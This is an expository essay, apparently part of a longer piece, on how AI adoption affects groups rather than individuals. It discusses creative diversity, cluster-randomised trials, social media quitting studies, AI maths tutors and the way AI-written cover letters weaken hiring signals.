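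Average quality was harder to predict than diversity, even though its formula is simpler. It was lower than predicted in all three groups. Where AI supplied only ideas, quality was 5% below the human-only level instead of the predicted 5% above it. People who accept help may differ from those who decline it, and having a choice may also change how people work. This is the ordinary problem of an unrepresentative sample, which can occur alongside an error between levels.

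### Whether people should have the ideas first

People often suggest coming up with ideas yourself and letting AI help afterwards. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this with 644 writers, who completed sentences such as "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about a boring class or a disgusting meal. Some wrote alone. Some first saw five finished metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation. Others invented the metaphor themselves and then received AI suggestions for the explanation only.

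Seeing AI metaphors raised a metaphor's similarity to the rest of its pool by 0.036, from about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. When AI helped only with the explanations, the increase was 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. But this comparison covers only the metaphors, which that group wrote without AI. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, that group's texts were also more alike than those of people writing alone, because the wording had converged even though the ideas stayed varied.

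These results seem to conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that AI ideas did little harm as long as people wrote the text. The kind of idea the AI supplied may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues had the AI suggest phrases of three to five words, which left the writer to invent nearly everything, while Dong and Yakura's participants could submit a suggested metaphor unchanged. If so, how much of the final work comes from AI matters more than whether AI is used at the start or the end.

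Human planning can also increase diversity when AI does nearly everything else. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each story passed through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. The all-human chains ended with a diversity of 0.53 and a creativity rating of 4.35 out of 7, compared with 0.19 and 5.10 for the all-AI chains. The researchers then put people into a single role in an otherwise automated chain. Human planners increased diversity without lowering the creativity ratings, and the increase lasted through all the later AI stages. People who revised the stories also increased diversity, but their stories got lower creativity ratings.

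Li and colleagues measured these improvements against chains with no people in them, so their results do not show that a human plan restores the diversity of human writing. They also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model.

### Mixing models and rewarding originality

A developer could also make the AI more varied. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the single model with five models and added personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. The diversity of copied works rose by 44% of the human-only level for hypotheses and 46% for stories. More than half of that gain came from giving personas to the original model, and the rest from adding the other models. With such a mixture, diversity in several settings was highest at partial adoption, as in the example with a between-set difference of 0.7.

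In other experiments, personas have worked less consistently. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, had three models write stories and smartphone slogans and list unusual uses for common objects. Personas increased diversity in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5.4's slogans improved the most, from 18% of human diversity to about 93%. Dong and Yakura gave models the backgrounds of their human participants, including age, education and first language, but the best set of simulated writers reached only 75% of the diversity of people writing alone.

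Several competing AI companies may not produce the same benefit as a deliberate mixture. Dong and Yakura cite evidence that different companies' models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. If each assistant tends to suggest the same plot, people's use of different assistants adds little diversity.

Participants' motives matter too. Doshi and Hauser paid nothing extra for originality, and a participant who wants to finish quickly has little reason to reject the AI's first suggestion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two trials in which half the participants could win a bonus for originality and the other half could win one for technical quality. In each half, some wrote alone and others could converse freely with GPT-5 Mini. In the first trial, 200 people were asked to write a short story, and in the second, 400 people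 were asked to write a sales pitch for a digital camera.

Among the AI users in the second trial, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller trial most differences pointed the same way, but none was statistically significant. People rewarded for originality still consulted the AI but kept less of its text. In the second trial, the median share of a pitch that came from AI was 67% for this group and 87% for those rewarded for quality. An AI judge rated the work of those rewarded for originality somewhat lower on technical quality.

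Even with the originality bonus, texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons across the two trials. Jo and Raghavan gave the originality bonus only to the top entries, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so some of the originality bonus's effect may come from competition rather than from the request to be original.

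Their most useful result for interpreting other experiments may be that the AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts participants submitted after editing. Estimates of AI's effect on a population's writing that are based on the model's raw output will therefore exaggerate the loss of diversity, unless most people copy and paste. However, experienced AI users kept more of the AI's text. If experience makes people rely more on AI, the loss could grow as a population gets used to it, but experienced users may have differed from other users to begin with.

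### Websites made with AI

Most of these experiments involve a few sentences written for strangers. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied higher-stakes work, the websites that 73 graduate students made for 73 real businesses. The students described what they wanted in ordinary language, and an AI tool, usually Lovable, built the site. The students had a strong reason to be original because the grading scheme rewarded design that "avoids generic AI aesthetics".

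The businesses included taco trucks, wedding photographers and a school in India, but many of the sites looked alike. Boussioux and colleagues compared images of the homepages and estimated that they were about as diverse as a set with six to twelve equally common designs. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms and a barber.

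The students did not seem to notice. Among the 58 who completed a survey, neither satisfaction with the AI nor opinion of the site's quality was detectably related to how unusual the site was. In nine recorded sessions, only 3.4% of the students' spoken judgements mentioned originality, according to a preliminary analysis by an AI model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) offers the explanation that AI users can easily see whether a work is good but cannot see whether other people are getting much the same thing. If so, asking users how original their work is would be a poor way to detect a loss of diversity, however many users researchers ask.

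Boussioux and colleagues had no comparison group of sites made without AI, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance AI caused. Small-business websites tend to look alike anyway, and these students had the same instructor and saw the same examples. Earlier research found that websites became more similar after 2007, partly because designers used the same software libraries. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI reduced variety, although it is good evidence that asking for originality does not guarantee variety.

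### Whether the measured similarity matters

An embedding score might change without any reader noticing a difference. The best evidence that people do notice is Nguyen and colleagues' sorting exercise, in which the number of groups that people found in each of ten sets of hypotheses had a correlation of 0.98 with the embedding measure. Two of the sets inflate that correlation, because they consisted of nearly interchangeable AI answers, which any reasonable measure would rank as the least diverse. The result shows that embeddings can detect a collapse in diversity, but not that they can rank sets that differ only a little, as those in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did.

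Embeddings also don't separate what a text says from how it says it. Li and colleagues found that AI revisers mostly paraphrased and elaborated, while people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. Paraphrasing can raise the measured diversity of a set of stories without adding new events. There is no standard measure of diversity, so Jo and Raghavan chose 11 measures in advance. In their first trial, the measures based on shared words and phrases showed almost no difference in diversity between the final stories written with and without AI, but most of the embedding measures still showed a difference.

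Azad and Baten's results for unusual uses of objects depended heavily on the measure. On the embedding measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 31% of human diversity. When they counted how often two answers expressed the same use, Claude had 72%, and the other two models had 87% and 94%. The models were less diverse than people on both measures, but someone looking for new uses for a car tyre would probably care more about how often the uses were repeated.

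Even a real loss of diversity may cost nothing. Azad and Baten express this in a model of the cost to one user when X other people use the same AI:

cost = V·(1 − e^(−XΔ))

Here V is the value of being distinctive, and Δ is how much more alike two AI outputs are than two human ones. If V is zero, similarity causes no loss, however many people use the AI. A company gains nothing from a fire-safety notice that differs from everyone else's, and may lose by it. A slogan, however, is worth little if three competitors have it too. With the Δ for GPT-5.4's slogans, a company would lose 28% of V if the AI had one other user, and 96% if it had ten. These percentages deserve little trust because they come from treating a difference in similarity scores as the probability that two slogans clash, but the comparison between slogans and safety notices doesn't depend on them.

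The distance between businesses also matters. A bakery's customers will probably never see the website of a photographer in another city, so the resemblance harms neither business. Boussioux and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first sight and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. A typical site may therefore be better for a business that depends on first impressions.

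Diversity matters most when people need only one success from many attempts. Suppose ten laboratories look for a treatment, each with its own approach and a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Then suppose an AI assistant raises each laboratory's chance to 30% but leads all ten to the same approach, so that they succeed or fail together. Each laboratory is more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one finds a treatment falls from 89% to 30%.

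Real cases are rarely this extreme, and better ideas can make up for some loss of variety. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI ideas raised the novelty ratings of native English speakers' weakest metaphors by 7.5 points out of 100 and those of their best by 4.5. For non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors' ratings improved. Finding out whether whole fields of work are narrowing requires long-running records, such as scientific publications and chess games.

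If the ten laboratories were instead ten clinics, each treating its own patients, the same assistant would be an improvement. The expected number of successful clinics would rise from two to three, whether or not they all used the same approach. Sharing an approach would still make it more likely that they all failed at once.

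## Trials that assign whole groups

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study worked alone, but when people affect one another, researchers have to compare groups with different adoption rates. A cluster-randomised trial creates such groups by assigning whole schools, towns or households to treatment or control.

### Assigning groups, then people within them

Suppose researchers studying the translators from the earlier example find 40 towns that each have a separate market for translations. They pick 20 towns at random, give every translator there an AI assistant, and keep it out of the other 20. Average weekly earnings, in hundreds of dollars, are 9 in the towns with the assistant and 10 in the towns without it. The difference of −1 is the global effect.

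Earnings might have fallen because the assistant made each translator less productive, or because it lowered prices for all of them even though it helped each one. A two-stage trial, also called a saturation trial, can distinguish between these explanations. In the first stage, researchers randomly assign each town an adoption rate, such as 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. In the second, they randomly choose which translators in each town get the assistant.

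In the towns at 25%, users would earn 11.25 and non-users 9.25. In the towns at 75%, they would earn 9.75 and 7.75. Comparing users with non-users in the same town gives the personal benefit of +2. Comparing non-users across towns shows the damage from other people's use, because non-users' earnings fall from 10 to 9.25 to 7.75 as adoption rises. The intermediate rates also show whether the damage grows steadily or begins only after most of a town has adopted.

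Felton suggests a smaller version for cases where most spillovers pass between close friends. Researchers could assign one teenager and her closest friends to quit social media together, and another teenager and his closest friends to keep using it. This might capture most of the group effect without needing a whole school to cooperate.

### The price of assigning groups

Members of a group tend to resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated person would. If every group has m members, and a share ρ of the variance in outcomes lies between groups, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as an individual trial for the same precision. With 50 classes of 25 pupils and ρ at 0.2, that factor is 5.8, so the 1,250 pupils give about the same precision as 216 independent ones. Doubling the size of each class raises this equivalent number only to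 about 231, while doubling the number of classes raises it to 431. A two-stage trial needs even more groups because it divides them among several adoption rates.

Assigning people to groups at random removes only part of the problem, because members may still become more alike by talking. Fu and colleagues discuss an experiment by Mendelberg and colleagues that put 470 people into 94 discussion groups of five. If members of such groups influence one another, treating them as independent in the analysis will make the results look more precise than they are.

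Compliance is harder to deal with. Trials usually report the effect of assignment, known as the intention-to-treat effect, which averages over people who used the tool and people who ignored it. If assignment raises scores by 2 points and half the pupils use the tool, researchers often divide 2 by 0.5 and report an effect of 4 points on users. This calculation assumes that assignment did nothing for the other half. In a classroom that may be false, because a pupil who never opens the tutor can copy the method of a neighbour who does. The 4-point estimate would then wrongly include gains made by pupils who never used the tool. Felton notes that when people affect one another and many don't comply, researchers can work out only a range for the effect on those who do.

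A tool's effects can also spread between groups. Pupils in a treated school may share an AI tutor's explanations with friends in a control school, which makes the tutor look less useful than it is. Spillover can also make a tool look better. If translators in the treated towns use an AI assistant to win work from the control towns, earnings in the control towns fall, and the assistant appears less harmful to earnings than it would be if everyone had it. Larger groups reduce spillover, but there are fewer of them to assign. For effects that pass through national news media or the law, the natural group is a country, and nobody will randomise enough countries for a trial.

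### The dispute over social media

In the dispute over social media and mental health, researchers have argued at length about whether trials that assign individuals can settle a claim about society. In the largest experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users before the 2020 US election and randomly assigned them to deactivate their accounts for either six weeks or one. According to Northeastern Global News, the control group's week off helped to rule out effects of the deactivation process itself.

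Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week without it. For Instagram, the figure was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, a sceptic about the harms of social media, told Reason (2025) that we can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before an election. Also, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment. These are ordinary problems of generalising and could have made the effect look too small or too large.

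Reviews of smaller trials have produced conflicting results. Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, not clearly different from zero. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found that breaks from social media of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones helped by about 0.16. Another analysis, of 32 trials, found improvements of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review which found that people who gave up the platforms entirely felt neither better nor worse.

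Sceptics conclude that if social media were the main cause of the steep decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012, quitting should help more than it did in these trials. Critics of social media answer that the trials estimate only the local effect of quitting. Felton compares them to asking one resident of a badly ventilated building full of smokers to give up cigarettes, when her neighbours' smoke would still harm her lungs. A teenager who deletes Instagram may still see posts on her friends' phones, catch their anxiety, and miss the plans they make online. If she becomes lonelier as a result, the trial would record a harm from quitting even though the whole class would benefit from quitting together.

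Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, support this answer with a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on their campus would give up the app too, they were on average willing to pay for it to happen. About 58% preferred a world without Instagram, including more than half of its active users.

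This is good evidence that the value of an app to one student depends on whether the others use it. A study of individual purchases would suggest that students benefit from TikTok, since they demand money to leave, but would not show that many feel trapped on it. However, this evidence is about students' preferences, not their mental health. A student might want everyone off TikTok because it wastes time, even if it doesn't make them depressed.

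Critics also have some evidence from whole communities. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and Haidt and Rausch cite a study that found symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it arrived on a campus. That comparison includes effects on students without accounts, which a trial that assigns individuals leaves out. But nobody assigned Facebook to colleges at random, and the Facebook of 2005 had little in common with today's apps. Most similar studies of the spread of fast internet also found harm. One found better mental health and attributed it to the jobs and business activity that came with the connection, which shows how many things can change in a community at once.

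A sceptic can accept that group effects exist and still object that an untested group effect is not evidence of a large one. Small results from individual trials are compatible with great harm, slight harm or no harm from mass adoption. It is also uncertain whether the group effect is harmful or beneficial. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch themselves cite, 52% of American teenagers said that social media makes them feel more accepted or supported in hard times, and some of them would lose that support if everyone left. If critics can attribute every small result to the scale of the trial, no individual trial could count against them, so they need to offer another prediction that could fail.

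Felton's position is compatible with this reply, since he does not fully endorse the critics' hypothesis. He also predicts that if scale matters, studies of groups should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. Haidt and Rausch go further. They conjecture that group effects "could turn out to be much larger" than individual ones, but they also scale up the individual results directly.

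One calculation applies an average improvement in wellbeing of 0.22 standard deviations, from trials of sustained reduction, to a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which scores below 41 suggest depression. Moving everybody up by 0.22 standard deviations reduces the share below 41 from about 7.7% to 5.0%, a fall of roughly a third. The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a small average change can have a large effect at the extremes. But it assumes that people near the threshold improve as much as everyone else, and that the average from trial volunteers holds for all young adults. The result also depends on the size of the average improvement. With the 0.060 from the Facebook experiment, the share falls by about a tenth.

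### Individuals and households in Indonesia

Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani tested the prediction about scale in a trial in 30 Indonesian cities between November 2025 and January 2026. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, a set of slides published by Mujani's research firm, SMRC, describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,502 adults who used social media daily or almost daily. They asked 399 of them to give it up for a month and another 701 to give it up along with any willing adults in their household. The remaining 402 carried on as usual. An app blocked the platforms on participants' phones. The second survey was completed by 94% of participants.

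The following table shows how much each group changed compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Asked to quit alone | Asked to quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Overall wellbeing | +0.8 | +1.6 |

Quitting with the household had a larger effect than quitting alone on every outcome except depression. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, quitting alone had a statistically significant effect only on sleep, while quitting with the household had significant effects on anxiety, sleep and overall wellbeing. SMRC concluded that quitting collectively benefits mental health more broadly.

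That conclusion is premature. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant, especially when one group is much larger. The two groups differ by 0.8 points on overall wellbeing, which is half the household group's advantage over the control group, and the uncertainty is about the same for both comparisons. The household effect would therefore have to be about four standard errors from zero for the 0.8-point difference to reach the usual threshold of two. The slides do not report a direct test of that difference.

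Even a clear difference would have more than one explanation. Housemates who joined in also earned 400,000 to 600,000 rupiah each, so these families expected more money. Participants may also have found it easier to stay offline when others at home did the same. That would be an advantage of quitting together, but it is different from escaping the effects of other people's use.

On the other hand, the trial may understate what a whole household would gain. Felton reports that only about 33% of the housemates complied, so the rest stayed on social media, as did the participants' friends and colleagues. All the participants were adults, and only a fifth were born in 1997 or later, whereas the dispute is mainly about teenagers and their classmates. The trial is therefore a weak test of the critics' hypothesis, and its result slightly favours their view.

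CSMaP's *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their own social media use for two weeks. This will show whether the individual effect varies, for example between rich and poor countries. It will not show what happens when a whole school or town cuts back, and adding more countries would not change that, because each person would still cut back individually.

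The same dispute could easily arise over AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 625 people and paid those in the treatment group $80 each if they gave up AI. They chose that number to detect an effect size of at least 0.3, five times the Facebook result. Participants who quit became less lonely and spent more time with others. If their friends had also given up AI, those friends might have had more time to talk, and the benefit could have been larger.

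### AI tutors in classrooms

Schools are convenient for group trials because they already divide pupils into classes and grades and test them regularly. Two trials published in 2026 used these divisions to test AI tutors in mathematics.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, describes the first trial, which took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. The researchers randomly chose 24 of 48 classrooms and asked their teachers to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their regular lessons.

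The second trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended small remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers.

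| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit assigned | Classroom | Grade within a school |
| Groups (treated / control) | 24 / 24 | 28 / 25 |
| Use of the AI tutor | 69.0% of students | 96% tried it, but the median student used it on a third of practice days |
| Effect of assignment on test scores | +0.258 standard deviations after eight weeks | About +0.06 standard deviations per school year |

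The Sierra Leone result is less precise than you might expect from the number of students. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report by Google's LearnLM Team and its partner Fab AI, gives 1,763 students and a p-value of 0.029. This implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. If the researchers could have randomised the same students individually, without spillovers, the interval would have been about 0.17 to 0.35. The Tennessee effect was also close to the smallest that 53 groups can detect, and one of the stricter tests gave a p-value of 0.051.

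The two trials differed in more than the AI they used, so their results don't show that Gemini is a better tutor than Khanmigo. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the AI into their lessons, and the comparison was with regular teaching. In Tennessee, pupils had to decide to ask the tutor for help, and in all but four of the 18 schools, the control sessions included other educational software. The Tennessee trial therefore estimates the benefit of replacing one form of remedial teaching with another, which is what a district considering the program would want to know.

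### Offering a tutor and using it

Oreopoulos and Low distinguish the effect of assigning a grade to the program from the effect of taking part. Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, so a growing share of assigned pupils no longer attended. In the second year, assignment raised scores by 0.084 standard deviations, and the implied effect of a full year's participation was 0.14. If pupils who left kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high, because it was calculated as if only those who stayed had gained.

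In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called the larger figure "the number I want to anchor on". That figure is a reasonable estimate for a pupil who will attend all year, but a district deciding whether to adopt the program should expect an average effect closer to 0.06 to 0.08 across all the pupils it assigns.

But "participation" here means attending the sessions, so neither figure measures the effect of using the AI tutor. Among 563 pupils with records from the second year, the median pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or requests for jokes.

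The gain per hour of practice, about 0.007 standard deviations, was within the range that an earlier study found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the program probably worked mainly through structured practice. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every treated grade received both the practice and the tutor. Separating their effects would require a third set of grades that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

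Use has also been low outside Tennessee. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutoring program, in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were expected to complete two 30-minute sessions. A trial that pays volunteers to work with a tutor for an hour would be a poor guide to what happens in such districts, even if students did not influence one another.

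In Sierra Leone, dividing 0.258 by the 69.0% uptake would give an effect of about 0.37 on students who used Gemini. This again assumes that the others gained nothing from being in the same class. They may well have gained, since the teacher had planned half of the lessons around the tool and classmates could discuss its explanations. They could also have learned less if the teacher spent the lesson helping others with the software. The whole-class effect of 0.258 includes any such gains or losses, so it is the safer basis for predicting results in similar classes elsewhere.

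### Spillovers between students

Assigning whole classes allows the result to include spillovers between classmates, but does not show how large they are. To measure them, researchers would need classes in which only some students, chosen at random, had the tutor. The Sierra Leone trial had no such classes because it assigned each classroom as a unit. It also had an average of four classrooms per school, and if treated and control students at the same school shared what they had learned, the estimated effect would be too small.

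The Tennessee trial came closer to a two-stage design. Oreopoulos and Low first randomly decided whether one or two of a school's three grades would get the program, then randomly chose the grades. They could therefore check whether pupils in control grades did better when more of their school was treated. They found no sign of such a spillover, but the test was too weak to rule out a moderate one. The test also covered only spillover between grades in the same school, which rarely shared a remedial teacher, and not spillover between pupils sitting next to each other.

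Oreopoulos and Low also had practical problems with group assignment. They excluded one school because its staff had violated the random assignment by moving pupils between grades. Another school had too few staff to run the sessions. The program was assigned to grades, and pupils move up a grade each year, so a quarter of the second year's control pupils had been in the program the year before. Any lasting benefit to them would make the second year's effect look smaller than it was.

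Even a successful trial of this kind covers only a small part of an education system. Assignment to the program in Tennessee raised pupils by an average of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, so they overtook some pupils elsewhere. If every American pupil had the program, they might all learn more mathematics, but the average pupil would be back at the 50th percentile once the test's publisher updated its national comparison. The same applies to anything schools allocate by rank, such as a fixed number of places in a selective course.

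## Hiring: a natural experiment and a market model

Employers allocate jobs by rank too, since each job goes to one applicant. Suppose ten equally good translators apply for a job, and the employer is twice as likely to choose any applicant with an AI-written cover letter as any applicant without one. If one translator uses AI, her chance of getting the job rises from 10% to 18%, and everyone else's falls to 9%. If five use it, they each have a 13% chance and the others each have a 7% chance. If all ten use it, everyone is back to 10%. A trial run before all ten use it would show that AI doubles an applicant's chances, even though the number of people hired stays at one.

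AI may also lead the employer to choose a worse applicant. Economists call a tailored cover letter a signal, meaning a costly action from which others can infer something they cannot observe. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because it costs weaker applicants more. Suppose a tailored letter takes $5 worth of a good applicant's time and $15 worth of a weak one's, and raises the expected earnings of either by $10. Only good applicants will write one, so employers can infer that anyone who sends one is good, even if the letter contains no useful facts. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for everybody, weak applicants will send tailored letters too, and employers will learn nothing from receiving one.

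### Trials on individual applicants

The largest trial took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people joining an online labour market. A random half got software that suggested corrections to their résumés but could not write text. They were 8% more likely than the other half to find work within a month, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the software should have misled employers into hiring people who disappointed them. Wiles and colleagues therefore preferred a "clarity view", in which better writing helps employers recognise applicants' abilities.

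If that view is right, universal use of such software might improve hiring. But the 8% doesn't show that total hires would rise, because jobseekers with the software may have taken work from others. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this effect, but they expected it to be small because newcomers compete with established workers on the platform. That is a reason to trust the comparison between the two groups of newcomers, but the trial would not show any jobs lost by established workers, because they were not part of it.

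Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, tested ChatGPT itself in spring 2024. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four multinational companies, and gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-3.5. The companies' recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants improved most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it. ChatGPT had mainly improved the standard parts of the letters, such as introductions and conclusions, while the recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity.

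In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters rated some of these letters. They could not tell better than chance which applicants had had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had, the recruiters gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it.

### An AI letter writer on a freelancing site

In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short tasks, gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generates a cover letter from the job description. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) treats this as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but that affected only some people.

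To estimate the effect on individuals, they compared how 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without it changed after the launch. Before the launch, those with access submitted about 19 bids in each week they were active, compared with 2 for the others. But the two groups tailored their letters to a similar degree and had similar rates of callbacks, which here means private messages from the employer. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month before the launch also complicated the comparison, and Cui and colleagues assumed that its effect had settled by then.

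Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, measured by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post. It also raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2%. The callback result is fragile because it could disappear if the two groups would have followed slightly different trends without the tool.

Cui and colleagues also compared the whole market before and after the launch, using 5.8 million bids. Before the launch, better-tailored letters got more callbacks. Afterwards this relationship was 52% weaker overall, 70% weaker for letters written with the tool and 36% weaker for letters written without it. Workers who still tailored their letters by hand therefore seem to have benefited less from doing so, although some letters in the second group may have been written with ChatGPT. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation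 score, which is based on past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger.

This change affected both workers with access and those without, so comparing the two groups could not have revealed it. Cui and colleagues add in an appendix that their individual estimate also includes any difference in how the market-wide changes affected the two groups.

Even the 5.2% may mostly reflect callbacks lost by workers without access. Workers with access submitted about 85% of all bids. If the overall share of bids that got a callback stayed the same, a gap of 0.38 percentage points would mean that workers with access gained only 0.06 points and the others lost 0.32.

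The before-and-after comparison is limited by the lack of a second market without AI, and the spread of ChatGPT probably explains part of the change. Over the five months after the launch, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task, though AI may still have changed who got the work.

### Modelling a market without signals

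In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same website to estimate what would happen if cover letters stopped working as signals altogether. They modeled the market for small coding jobs, with bids between $30 and $250, and estimated the model from about 957,000 applications sent before ChatGPT's release.

They measured effort as the time from when a worker first opened a job post to when she applied, which averaged about a minute and a half. To measure the signal, they had a language model grade every letter on nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. A letter one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. The same worker wrote better letters when she spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were more likely to complete the job with a five-star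 rating. This is good evidence that the letters worked as signals.

The data contain no direct measure of ability, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it from workers' choices. They assumed that each worker picks the bid b and the effort e that maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2·exp(a))

Here P is her chance of being hired, c is the lowest payment for which she would do the job, and a is her ability. The last term is the cost of effort, which is lower for more able workers.

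Suppose a worker bids $140 and has a 2% chance of being hired, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding one dollar more would gain her 2 cents on average. If $140 is her best bid, the lower chance of being hired must also cost her 2 cents, so her profit from the job must be $100 and c must be $40. Suppose also that another minute on the letter would raise her chance by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents to her. If she stops after two minutes, effort at that point must cost her 10 cents a minute, so her a must be about 3.0. If a worker with the same prospects stops after one minute, her a is only 2.3.

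Employers in the model see a worker's letter, bid, and characteristics such as country and reputation, but not effort or ability. Galdin and Silbert assumed that employers correctly judge the average ability of workers who have similar characteristics and send similarly good letters. Letter quality had a correlation of 0.55 with estimated ability, so letters were a useful but far from perfect guide to ability.

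They then computed three equilibria. In each one, no worker can do better by changing her own choices, and employers' beliefs about ability are right on average.

| Equilibrium | What workers choose | What employers know about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signalling | Bid and effort | The average for workers with similar letters and characteristics |
| No signalling | Bid | The average for workers with similar characteristics |
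| Full information | Bid | Each worker's exact ability |

The first is the market as it was before ChatGPT. The second is a market in which AI has made perfect letters free for everyone and changed nothing else. The third is a benchmark for how well the market could work if employers knew everything about ability. Going from the first to the second has these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
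| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Share of job posts that lead to a hire | From 40.9% to 40.2% |
| Average winning bid | From $108 to $103 (−5%) |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus the costs of working and applying) | −4% |
| Employers' surplus (value of the work minus pay) | Less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

The number of hires barely changes, as in the example of the ten translators, but employers hire different people. Without signals, workers have to compete mainly on price. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they find it harder to lower their bids. Able workers with high costs lose the most and are hired 24% less often. Employers end up with less able workers but also pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

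The actual market provides only a loose check on these figures. The average winning bid was 4.6% lower after ChatGPT's release than before, close to the model's 5%. But the average of all bids fell by almost as much, and applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so other changes could easily have lowered the winning bids.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The changes in hiring depend first on letters becoming useless as signals. After March 2024, employers still valued a letter one standard deviation better as much as a $15 lower bid, so the market had not reached the no-signalling equilibrium. But the quality of a letter no longer detectably predicted whether the worker would complete the job with five stars, so employers may have been giving weight to letters that were no longer useful as signals.

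The way workers edit AI drafts may still convey some information. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted over 75% of the tool's letters within a minute, but that the same worker was more likely to win a job after spending longer on the draft. This is only a correlation, and workers may spend longer on drafts for jobs that suit them.

The result also depends on employers having little other information about ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If they explained most of it, losing the letters would hardly matter. But "ability" here means only the part that workers could signal through letters. The model has a separate term for the value of a worker's characteristics, under which employers value a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than a newcomer with the same bid and "ability". Some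 of that $87 may reflect real skill, so the top fifth of workers by "ability" are not necessarily the best fifth overall, and the quality of hires may fall by less than the figures suggest.

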